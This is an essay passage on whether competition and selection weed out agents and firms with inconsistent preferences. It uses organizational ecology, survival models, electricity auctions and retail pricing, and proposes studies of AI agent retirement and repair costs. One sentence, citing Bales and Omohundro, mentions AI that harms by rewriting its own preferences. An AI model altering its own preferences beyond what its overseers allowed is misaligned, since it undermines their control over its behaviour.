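An agent with firm cyclic preferences could be reliable in this sense, since it makes the same circular trades every time. Accountability would put more pressure on it, because if it had to explain why it swapped A for C, C for B and B for A, its operator might notice the contradiction. But each explanation could sound reasonable by itself, so the operator would have to compare all three.

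Hannan and Freeman also expected reliable organizations to resist change, because they depend on stable routines. In *The evolution of inertia*, Hannan, Pòlos and Carroll (2004) model this idea mathematically and prove that in a population with no new entrants, selection raises the median level of architectural inertia, or resistance to changes in an organization's basic structure. The effect is stronger when the parts of an organization depend on each other in intricate ways that its members can't easily see. In such an organization, a change in one department can force unplanned changes in others.

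If the theorem describes real firms, selection may preserve some kinds of waste. Suppose the bicycle wholesaler could end its contradictory orders by merging the sales and finance departments. This would save $5,000 a year, but if the merger went badly, the company might lose its largest customers. A rival that accepts the waste could be more likely to survive. Bales and Omohundro raise a similar problem about AI, which can do harm when it rewrites its own preferences to repair them.

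### Crowded industries

An organization's chance of survival also depends on how many others like it there are. Carroll explains this with two forces. Customers, lenders and workers are wary of a new type of organization, but people take it for granted as more appear, which makes it easier for all of them to stay open. Sociologists call this legitimation. But the organizations also compete for the same resources, and doubling their number from 10 to 20 raises the number of possible rivalries between pairs from 45 to 190.

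In the model, failure rates therefore fall as a population first grows and rise again once it becomes crowded. Carroll says most tests support this, and attributes the few contrary results mainly to flawed research, such as studies that leave out an industry's early years. He helped develop the model, so his assessment isn't independent. He also admits that the model doesn't explain why the number of firms in mature industries often falls so steeply.

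Firms founded in crowded periods also keep failing at higher rates later on. Carroll thinks this may be the model's most robust result, and suggests that these firms start with few resources or have to settle for the poorest parts of the market. If he is right, a firm that opened in a crowded year could fail while an equally efficient firm that opened ten years earlier survived. But crowded periods may also attract less able founders, which would explain some of the difference in failure rates.

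### A restaurant with money in the bank

In Daniel Levinthal's random-walk model (1991), early luck can protect an organization for years. As in Dutta and Radner's model, an organization fails when its capital reaches zero.

Suppose 1,600 restaurants open with $100,000 each, and every year each of them is equally likely to gain or lose $100,000. After the first year, 800 have run out of money and closed. The others have $200,000, so none of them can fail in the second year. In the third year 200 close, and in the fifth year another 100, which leaves 500.

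The failure rate among open restaurants falls from 50% in the first year to 25% in the third and 17% in the fifth. The older restaurants fail less often because they have more money. All the restaurants are equally good and none learns anything, so an observer would be wrong to conclude that the bad ones had closed or that the survivors had learned to run a restaurant.

A restaurant that starts with $300,000 has a 22% chance of closing within five years, compared with 69% for one that starts with $100,000. The extra money can outweigh bad management. If a third restaurant starts with $300,000 but wastes so much that its chance of a good year is only 45%, it has a 29% chance of closing within five years, which still makes it much more likely to survive than the better-run restaurant that started with $100,000.

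The wasteful restaurant loses $10,000 a year on average, so it will eventually use up its reserve, but this takes an average of 30 years. An inconsistent agent with a large balance could be in the same position, and anyone who compared it with its rivals after five years would probably see nothing wrong.

Restaurants do learn. In *Founding Condition, Learning and Organizational Life Chances*, Le Mens, Hannan and Polos (2011) let the average yearly change in capital vary over time, and estimated a model of this kind for American microbreweries and brewpubs. They argue that when organizations can learn, their founding conditions affect their survival in more complicated ways than earlier theories recognized. For example, a large reserve might give a brewer time to correct his mistakes or let him put off correcting them.

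### Owners with nowhere better to go

Many firms close before they run out of money, and others stay open although their owners could earn more elsewhere. Javier Gimeno and colleagues explained this in 1997 with a threshold, the level of performance below which an owner gives up. The threshold depends on the owner as well as the business.

Suppose two bookshops perform equally well, each earning its owner $40,000 a year. One owner could make $60,000 as an accountant, and she values running the shop at an extra $5,000 a year, so she closes it. The other could make only $35,000 elsewhere and stays open. If the accountant's shop had earned $50,000, she would still have closed it, and the shop that earned less would have survived.

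Founders may also care about something other than profit. Carroll observes that young industries often resemble social movements, full of people devoted to a cause or a way of life. He suspects that the makers of alternative-fuel cars, who contributed to a rise in the number of American car producers after 1970, were people of this kind. Such an owner can accept low profits for decades and still have consistent preferences.

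Sometimes people other than the owners keep an organization open. Marshall Meyer and Lynne Zucker's 1989 book describes "permanently failing organizations", which perform badly for years without closing. If a paper mill is the only large employer in a town, its workers may accept lower wages and the council may cut its taxes, because both would lose more if it closed. Unlike a bank that hides a bad loan, the workers and council may know exactly how badly the mill is doing.

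An AI agent has no career to go back to, so its survival depends on its operator's threshold for replacing it. An operator with a cheap alternative will replace an agent that makes a modest profit, while an operator without one may keep an agent that does worse. Replacing an agent that is connected to a company's accounts, stock system and suppliers may cost $50,000, and no one will spend that to avoid losing $10 or even $1,000 a year.

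### Profitable but unproductive

Even owners who care only about money respond to profit rather than productivity. Productivity is how much a firm produces from its inputs, while profit also depends on the price it can charge, so a firm can be profitable without being productive. Lucia Foster, John Haltiwanger and Chad Syverson examined this distinction in a 2008 paper on which firms survive.

Suppose a cement plant near a city has costs of $50 a ton and can charge only $60 because it competes with several nearby plants. A plant in a remote valley has costs of $60 a ton but can charge $80 because no one else delivers there. The valley plant is less productive but makes twice as much profit per ton. If prices fall by $15 in both places, the city plant loses $5 on every ton and may close, while the valley plant still makes $5.

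Small producers multiplied in American brewing even though large ones dominated the industry. According to Carroll, the number of brewers fell to 43 in 1983 and then rose to more than 400 by 1995. Of 200 breweries counted in late 1989, 25 were mass producers, 71 were microbreweries and 104 were brewpubs, which sell beer where they brew it. Carroll quotes the economist Victor Tremblay as saying that microbrewery beer sold for about twice the price of ordinary beer. A small brewery probably uses more labour per barrel than a large one, but it can survive if its customers will pay the difference.

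Barrels per worker alone can't show whether selection in brewing has gone wrong. Tremblay objected that microbreweries hardly compete with mass producers, and compete more directly with imported beer. Carroll replied that microbreweries and mass producers use the same ingredients and similar methods, so they might compete in future. The dispute matters because selection can remove a wasteful firm only if a better one can take its customers. Similarly, an agent that trades inconsistently may keep its job because it is the only one that can read a company's old invoices.

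### When closures help

Replacement can still raise productivity considerably. Write s for a firm's share of an industry's workers and a for its output per worker, and mark the later values with a prime. The change in the industry's average output per worker is then

Σ s(a′ − a) + Σ (s′ − s)a′.

The first sum is the improvement within firms, and the second is the effect of workers moving between them. Suppose a haulage company with 40% of the drivers makes 50 deliveries per driver each week, and a more productive one with the other 60% makes 100. The average across all drivers is 80. A year later, the weaker company makes 55 deliveries per driver but has only 20% of the drivers, while the other still makes 100. The average is now 91. Improvement within the weaker company accounts for 2 of the 11 extra deliveries, and the movement of drivers accounts for the other 9.

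In the Chinese closures that Hsieh and Song studied, the state firms that closed were far less productive than surviving private firms, which shows that inefficient firms can be more likely to close. But it took a change in government policy to close most of them, and the remaining state firms still lagged behind private ones years later. The gap wouldn't have lasted that long if competition eliminated inefficiency quickly.

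The formula also resolves a criticism that Carroll discusses. The economist Richard Nelson objected that counting firms isn't enough, because their size and growth also matter. If nine small wasteful hauliers survive but carry only 2% of the goods, their survival matters little. Likewise, a thousand inconsistent AI agents with $10 each handle less money than one consistent agent with $1 million.

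Inefficient organizations tend to die out when their waste is large, their reserves are small and a better competitor can take over their customers. None of this evidence suggests that competition would reliably remove a firm for losing a thousandth of one percent of its resources each year.

### Agents that can be copied exactly

Organizational ecology may describe AI agents better than it describes firms. A firm can change as its staff learn and leave, while a trained model stays the same until someone changes its weights. If developers mostly retire old models and release new ones, the population of agents changes by replacement, much as Hannan and Freeman thought populations of firms change.

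Copying also meets one of Winter's conditions for selection, which is that behaviour has to persist. A successful restaurant that opens a second branch has to hire a new chef, who may cook differently, but a developer can run a second copy of a model with identical weights. The copies may still behave differently if they have different instructions, tools or memories, so an operator who wants to copy a successful agent has to copy those too.

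Small advantages add up when replacement is fast. Suppose 1% of agents are consistent, the rest lose 1% of their resources per round to circular trades, and each group grows in proportion to the resources it has left. The ratio of consistent to inconsistent agents then rises by about 1% a round, and consistent agents make up half the population after about 457 rounds. That takes 114 years if a round lasts three months, or 19 days if it lasts an hour. If the loss is only 0.001% a round, it takes about 460,000 rounds, which is more than 50 years even with hourly rounds.

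The calculation leaves out luck, which can let the worse version win. Suppose an operator has 100 places for agents and fills half with a consistent version and half with an inconsistent one. From time to time, an agent of one version replaces an agent of the other, and this goes on until only one version is left. If each such replacement favours the consistent version by odds of r to 1, its chance of filling all N places is

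1 / (1 + r^(−N/2)).

With 100 places and odds of 1.001 to 1, the consistent version wins 51.2% of the time. With 10,000 places and the same odds, it wins 99.3% of the time. Luck also matters in Carroll and Harrison's models of organizations, though the process is different. In those models, a weaker strategy sometimes becomes established early and stays.

Having many agents doesn't make selection more effective if they all use the same model. In the earlier calculation, if half the agents are consistent, their share rises by 0.25 percentage points in the first round. If only 1% are consistent, it rises by 0.01 points, and if none are, it can't rise at all. If a million agents have the same cyclic preference, selection among them can't remove it, however quickly operators replace them, and the richest may just have been lucky. Different instructions could create some variety, but only if they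 change the preference that causes the losses.

Sharing a model also makes replacement less like natural selection, because a company can move 10,000 agents to a new model with one decision. If it chooses the model for its coding ability, the agents may become more or less consistent by accident. But the company can also base its decision on the records of all 10,000 agents, which could let it detect a loss far too small to see in any one of them. Diagon, the simulated market that copied its richest agents, couldn't pool records this way because it judged each agent by its own wealth.

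### Records of retired agents

To settle how selection affects AI agents, researchers would need a register of every agent that operators had deployed, however briefly, and ideally the ones they had tested and rejected. If they studied only the agents still in use, they would miss the equivalent of the thousands of carmakers that failed before producing a car.

The register should list each agent's model, instructions, starting balance and profits, and the dates on which its operator copied or retired it. Researchers would also need logs of the agent's trades to estimate its loss rate, and a measure of its skill at its main job. They should record why the operator retired the agent, since its losses may not have been the reason if the developer withdrew the whole model.

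Researchers could then compare agents that did the same work, had similar skill and reserves, and started at about the same time, since luck and crowding early on can affect survival. If agents with higher loss rates were retired sooner and copied less often, that would be evidence that selection favours consistency. A difference that appeared only among agents with small balances would support the slack argument.

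Applying the formula for deliveries per driver to AI agents would show where any improvement came from. Suppose the agents' average loss rate, weighted by the money they handle, fell from 1% to 0.5% over two years. If it fell because operators moved money to agents that lost less, the improvement came from replacement. If it fell because agents that stayed in use lost less than before, then probably either operators had changed those agents' instructions or tools, or the agents had learned from their records.

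Even a strong link between losses and retirement might not mean that losses cause retirement, because an agent that trades in circles may also write poor reports, and its operator may retire it for those. Researchers could test this by asking some operators to let them refund the circular losses of a randomly chosen half of their agents. The refunds would leave the agents' behaviour unchanged but remove the effect of circular trading on their balances. If inconsistent agents that received refunds lasted longer than those that didn't, the losses were causing earlier retirement. If both groups lasted equally long, operators were retiring the agents for some other reason or weren't looking at the balances.

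## Whether the cost grows or shrinks with resources and reach

An operator that gives an agent more money will often also let it trade more. The money makes a loss of a given size easier to bear, but the extra trades can make the loss bigger. A rich agent may therefore be in more danger than a poor one if it has much greater reach, meaning that it makes more decisions, makes them faster, or trades larger sums.

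Nobody has measured how losses from inconsistency grow with resources or reach. The next three examples use invented figures and show only what would follow if the losses grew in a particular way.

### Three cents at a time

Suppose an agent has $1 million, earns 5% a year on it, and loses three cents each time it goes round the coffee drinker's cycle. Its income is $50,000 a year, or about $137 a day, which pays for 4,566 cycles a day. If it goes through fewer cycles than that, it gets richer every year and can continue for ever. If it goes through more, it has to spend some of its capital, so it earns less the next year and eventually runs out. In general, an agent that loses L dollars a year and earns interest at rate r can continue for ever if it starts with at least L/r.

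| Cycles | Yearly loss | How long $1 million lasts |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 a day | $10,950 | For ever |
| 5,000 a day | $54,750 | About 49 years |
| 10,000 a day | $109,500 | About 12 years |
| 1 a second | About $946,000 | About 13 months |
| 1,000 a second | About $946 million | About 9.3 hours |

At 5,000 cycles a day, interest makes the money last 49 years instead of 18. At one cycle a second it adds only about a week and a half, and at 1,000 a second it adds almost nothing. At that fastest rate, a second million dollars would keep the agent going for another 9.3 hours, and the agent would need about $19 billion to continue forever.

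The agent may also need most of its income for other expenses. If it has to spend $40,000 a year on computing, it has only $10,000 left, which covers 913 cycles a day.

Software can lose money this quickly. On August 1, 2012, a fault in the systems of Knight Capital, a financial firm, turned 212 small customer orders into millions of orders within 45 minutes. The SEC, which regulates US securities markets, found that Knight made more than 4 million trades and lost over $460 million. The loss nearly bankrupted the firm, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Knight Capital's massive trading error results in $12-million SEC fine* (2013). Before the market opened, an internal system had sent staff 97 emails that identified an error, but the SEC found that Knight did not act on them that day.

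A software error caused this loss, not inconsistent preferences. Knight lost an average of about $115 a trade. If it had lost a cent a trade, like the coffee drinker, its 4 million trades would have cost $40,000, which a firm of that size could easily have absorbed. But a year of trading at the same rate would have cost about $87 million, even at a cent a trade.

### Richer, but further behind

An agent's losses may also grow with its wealth. For example, an investment agent that manages twice as much money may make the same circular trades with sums twice as large.

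Suppose a consistent agent's wealth grows by 5% each period and an inconsistent agent's by 4.9%, and both start with $1 million. After 100 periods the consistent agent has about $132 million and the inconsistent one about $120 million. Neither is in any danger of running out. But the inconsistent agent's wealth relative to its rival's is multiplied by 1.049/1.05 each period, so it halves in

ln 2 / ln(1.05/1.049) ≈ 728 periods.

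If the loss lowers an agent's growth by one percentage point a period, then in about 72 periods its wealth halves relative to that of an agent without the loss. Starting with more money doesn't change how long this takes. If an agent's wealth would have grown by only 0.05% a period without the loss, and it loses 0.1% a period, its wealth will shrink however much it has.

Falling behind other agents in wealth does not harm an agent that has no rivals. If its purpose is to pay a school's heating bill, it can do so just as well when another agent has twice as much money. But if both agents want the only vacant shop on a busy street, the richer one can always outbid the other. An agent's relative wealth also matters if its operator keeps only the richest agents.

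In Orr, Lo and Zhang's (2017) model, investors divide their money between two assets, and the behaviour that survives depends on whether absolute or relative wealth counts. So anyone who claims that selection will eliminate an inconsistent agent needs to specify which kind of wealth determines survival.

Even when relative wealth counts, selection may take too long to matter. *Natural Selection in Financial Markets* (Yan, 2008) models investors with wrong beliefs about how fast the economy grows. If they are otherwise like everyone else, they eventually disappear. But with realistic numbers, this took so long that Yan called the process "excessively slow", and small differences in investors' preferences could reverse the result.

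### When a repair pays for itself

An agent that can afford a loss for ever may still be better off stopping it. Suppose it can correct the faulty rule by paying K once, and the rule loses L a year. If the agent discounts future money at a rate r, the losses it avoids are worth

L/(1 + r) + L/(1 + r)² + … = L/r

today, so the repair pays when L/r is greater than K.

If the repair costs $5,000 and the discount rate is 5%, the repair is worth making when the inconsistency loses the agent more than $250 a year. At three cents a cycle, that is about 23 cycles a day. The agent with $1 million can afford up to 4,566 cycles a day indefinitely, so between those two rates it could keep its inconsistency forever but would save money by correcting it.

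This calculation assumes that the agent would otherwise keep losing money forever, but developers often replace their models. If the developer will retire the model in a year and the correction won't carry over to the next one, the repair saves only one year's losses. It then saves more than it costs only if the agent goes through more than about 480 cycles a day.

Greater reach usually raises the loss from incoherent preferences (L) more than the difficulty of repairing them (K). For example, more copies of a model can lose more in total, but a developer can still correct them all with one fix. Making the same trade more often also increases the loss without making the repair harder.

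But some kinds of reach make preferences harder to repair. An agent that trades 1,000 goods instead of 100 has about a hundred times as many pairs of goods to check for cycles. A bad repair that leads an agent to misspend everything also does more harm when the agent has more to spend, so if two agents lose the same $10 a year to incoherent preferences, the richer one has more reason to leave its preferences alone.

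Extra money may also be worth less to a rich owner, which makes her less willing to give up anything other than money for a repair. Suppose an owner's utility is the logarithm of her wealth, W, so that gaining $200 adds about 200/W to it. If a repair that saves her $200 is free but takes an afternoon she values at 0.001 units of utility, it is worth her time only if she has less than $200,000. This effect disappears if the loss grows in proportion to her wealth, because losing 0.1% of her money reduces her utility by the same amount whether she has $200,000 or $200 million.

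### Selling electricity in Texas

If correcting a mistake costs about the same for every firm, firms with more at stake should make smaller mistakes. Hortaçsu and Puller (2008), in *Understanding strategic bidding in multi-unit auctions*, tested this with electricity producers in Texas. The producers sold most of their power under contracts. The grid operator also ran an auction, which handled about 2% to 5% of the electricity, to match supply with demand at short notice. For each hour, a firm submitted a schedule of how much it would raise or cut production at different prices.

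Hortaçsu and Puller knew each firm's cost of producing electricity, so they could calculate its most profitable schedule and compare that with the schedule the firm had submitted. On their scale, a firm scores 0% if it earns no more than it would have by staying out of the auction, and 100% if it earns as much as possible. Reliant, one of the two largest producers, scored 79%, earning $3,422 of a possible $4,333 an hour. Of the 35 firms, 22 scored below 20%, and most of these had much less to gain than Reliant.

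The weaker firms mostly asked too much for extra power and waited for too low a price before cutting production. On one day in May 2002, Guadalupe Power Partners could generate electricity for $28 a megawatt-hour. It offered no extra power until the price reached $33 and wouldn't reduce production until the price fell to $11, even though buying electricity was cheaper than generating it at any price below $28.

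Size doesn't fully explain the scores. Two small city utilities, Brownsville and Bryan, scored 50% and 45%, while Central Power and Light, a much larger company, scored 8%. On average, a firm that should have sold 1,000 megawatts more scored 52 percentage points higher, but this estimate is imprecise, with a standard error of 31 points.

A trader in this market told Hortaçsu and Puller that even a simple bidding desk would cost $3 million to set up and $1 million a year to run. At 5% interest, that comes to $1.15 million a year. South Houston Green Power could have made at most $60 an hour from the auction, or about $526,000 a year, so it was right not to set up a desk.

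It is less clear that Guadalupe was right. It missed out on about $2,240 an hour, so a desk that captured all of this would have paid for itself with about 513 such hours a year, or roughly two each weekday. Hortaçsu and Puller measured profits only in the early evening, when demand is high, so we can't tell whether Guadalupe missed out on as much in enough other hours.

Firms might have fixed this much more simply by assuming that their rivals would bid exactly as they had three days before. Hortaçsu and Puller calculated that the average firm would then have made $1,193 an hour out of a possible $1,204. They think this rule would have been easy to program, which suggests that many firms didn't know how much they were losing. Several firms told the researchers that they didn't have the resources to analyse their past bids. The firms improved by only about 10 percentage points a year.

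Hortaçsu, Luco and colleagues (2019) later studied the same market in *Does Strategic Ability Affect Efficiency?* and found that size was the best predictor of how well a firm anticipated its rivals' bids. Managers' education also mattered, but less. When the researchers simulated a large, skilled firm taking over a small firm's bidding, the market became more efficient because the small firm's cheap power stations ran more often. The large firm could apply the same skill to more power stations, just as a developer can apply one correction to more copies of a model.

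### Supermarkets that charge the same everywhere

Large retail chains seem to show the opposite. DellaVigna and Gentzkow's *Uniform Pricing in U.S. Retail Chains* (2019) found that most food, drugstore and mass-merchandise chains charge nearly the same prices in all their stores, even though their customers differ widely in income.

A chain could make more money by charging less where customers are more sensitive to prices. Suppose a 1% increase in price reduces sales by e%. In DellaVigna and Gentzkow's model, the most profitable price for an item that costs the chain c is

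c × e/(e − 1).

In the typical food chain, e ranges from about 2.22 in its less price-sensitive stores to about 2.81 in its more sensitive ones. If an item costs the chain $2, it should charge about $3.64 in the less sensitive stores and $3.10 in the more sensitive ones, a difference of 17%. The actual difference averages 0.4%.

DellaVigna and Gentzkow estimate that this costs the median food chain $16.1 million a year, or 1.6% of its revenue. As with the lamp shop's mistake, the loss is small as a percentage. But at a discount rate of 5%, ending it for good would be worth $322 million. The chains could get much of this money just by multiplying all the prices in a store by a single number based on local incomes. DellaVigna and Gentzkow think the engineering costs would be small compared with the gains.

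The researchers' estimate depends on a simple model of demand, and it falls somewhat when they use customers' responses over a quarter instead of a week. However, they found strong evidence that a store's prices depend on who owns it. When 114 stores changed chains, their prices quickly came to match the new chain's. A growing chain therefore applies the same pricing mistake in every store it acquires. Kim and Navarrete (2026), in *Lack of Uniform Prices or Lack of Uniform Retailers?*, add that some products have more uniform prices than others, even within the same category of food, so a chain may lose more on some products.

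DellaVigna and Gentzkow suspect that chains charge uniform prices mainly because of managerial inertia. To vary prices, a pricing team may have to persuade other departments to change their budgets and profit targets, and its members may get most of the blame if the change fails and little of the credit if it works. A former executive told DellaVigna and Gentzkow that uniform pricing was probably a missed opportunity, but that there were many others and this "may be one of the smaller ones". Chains may also fear that customers would object to paying different prices in different places, but the researchers doubt that this is the main reason, partly because grocery chains that sell petrol already vary its price between stores.

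The retail results resemble the electricity results more than they first seem to. Chains that lose more dollars from uniform pricing vary their prices more, while the percentage of revenue they lose makes no clear difference. We would expect this if overcoming inertia has a fixed cost, as setting up a bidding desk does. But the effect is small. On a scale from 0 (identical prices everywhere) to 1 (prices that vary as much as they should according to the model), food chains average about 0.09, and a chain that loses ten times as many dollars as another scores only about 0.035 higher.

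The difference may be partly because the large electricity producers had people whose job was to make money in the auction. A supermarket chain that has never varied its prices has no such team and no record of what it would have earned by doing so. A larger loss gives an organization more reason to correct its mistake, but someone has to notice the loss and be able to act on it.

Like the other evidence on firms, these results bear on incoherent preferences only by analogy.

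### Putting a price on the repair

Researchers could test how AI agents' losses grow by separately varying the money and reach of agents with a known preference cycle. Some would have $10,000 and others $1 million. Half of each group could make up to 10 trades a day, and the other half up to 1,000. Money protects the agents if those with a hundred times as much lose about the same amount, but not if they lose a hundred times as much because they trade larger sums. The researchers would also learn whether agents allowed to make more trades complete more cycles or just make more useful trades.

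Researchers could then offer the agents' operators a repair at a random price between $10 and $10,000, after showing half of them an estimate of the yearly loss. If the informed operators buy the repair whenever it costs less than it will save them, whatever the agent's balance, that fits the fixed-cost explanation for the electricity producers. If they buy it only when the loss is a noticeable part of the agent's balance, that supports the slack argument. If they turn down even cheap repairs that would prevent large losses, they are acting more like the supermarket chains. If informed operators buy many more repairs than the others, much of the problem is that operators don't know what their agents are losing.

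To study developers, researchers would need records of the inconsistencies each developer found, how many customers were using the model at the time, whether the developer corrected each inconsistency, and how many hours the correction took. If a correction takes about the same amount of work regardless of the number of customers, the most widely used models should get the most corrections. If the developer has to test each correction separately for every large customer, the work could grow as fast as the losses from the inconsistencies, and a widely used model could keep its inconsistencies as long as a little-used one.
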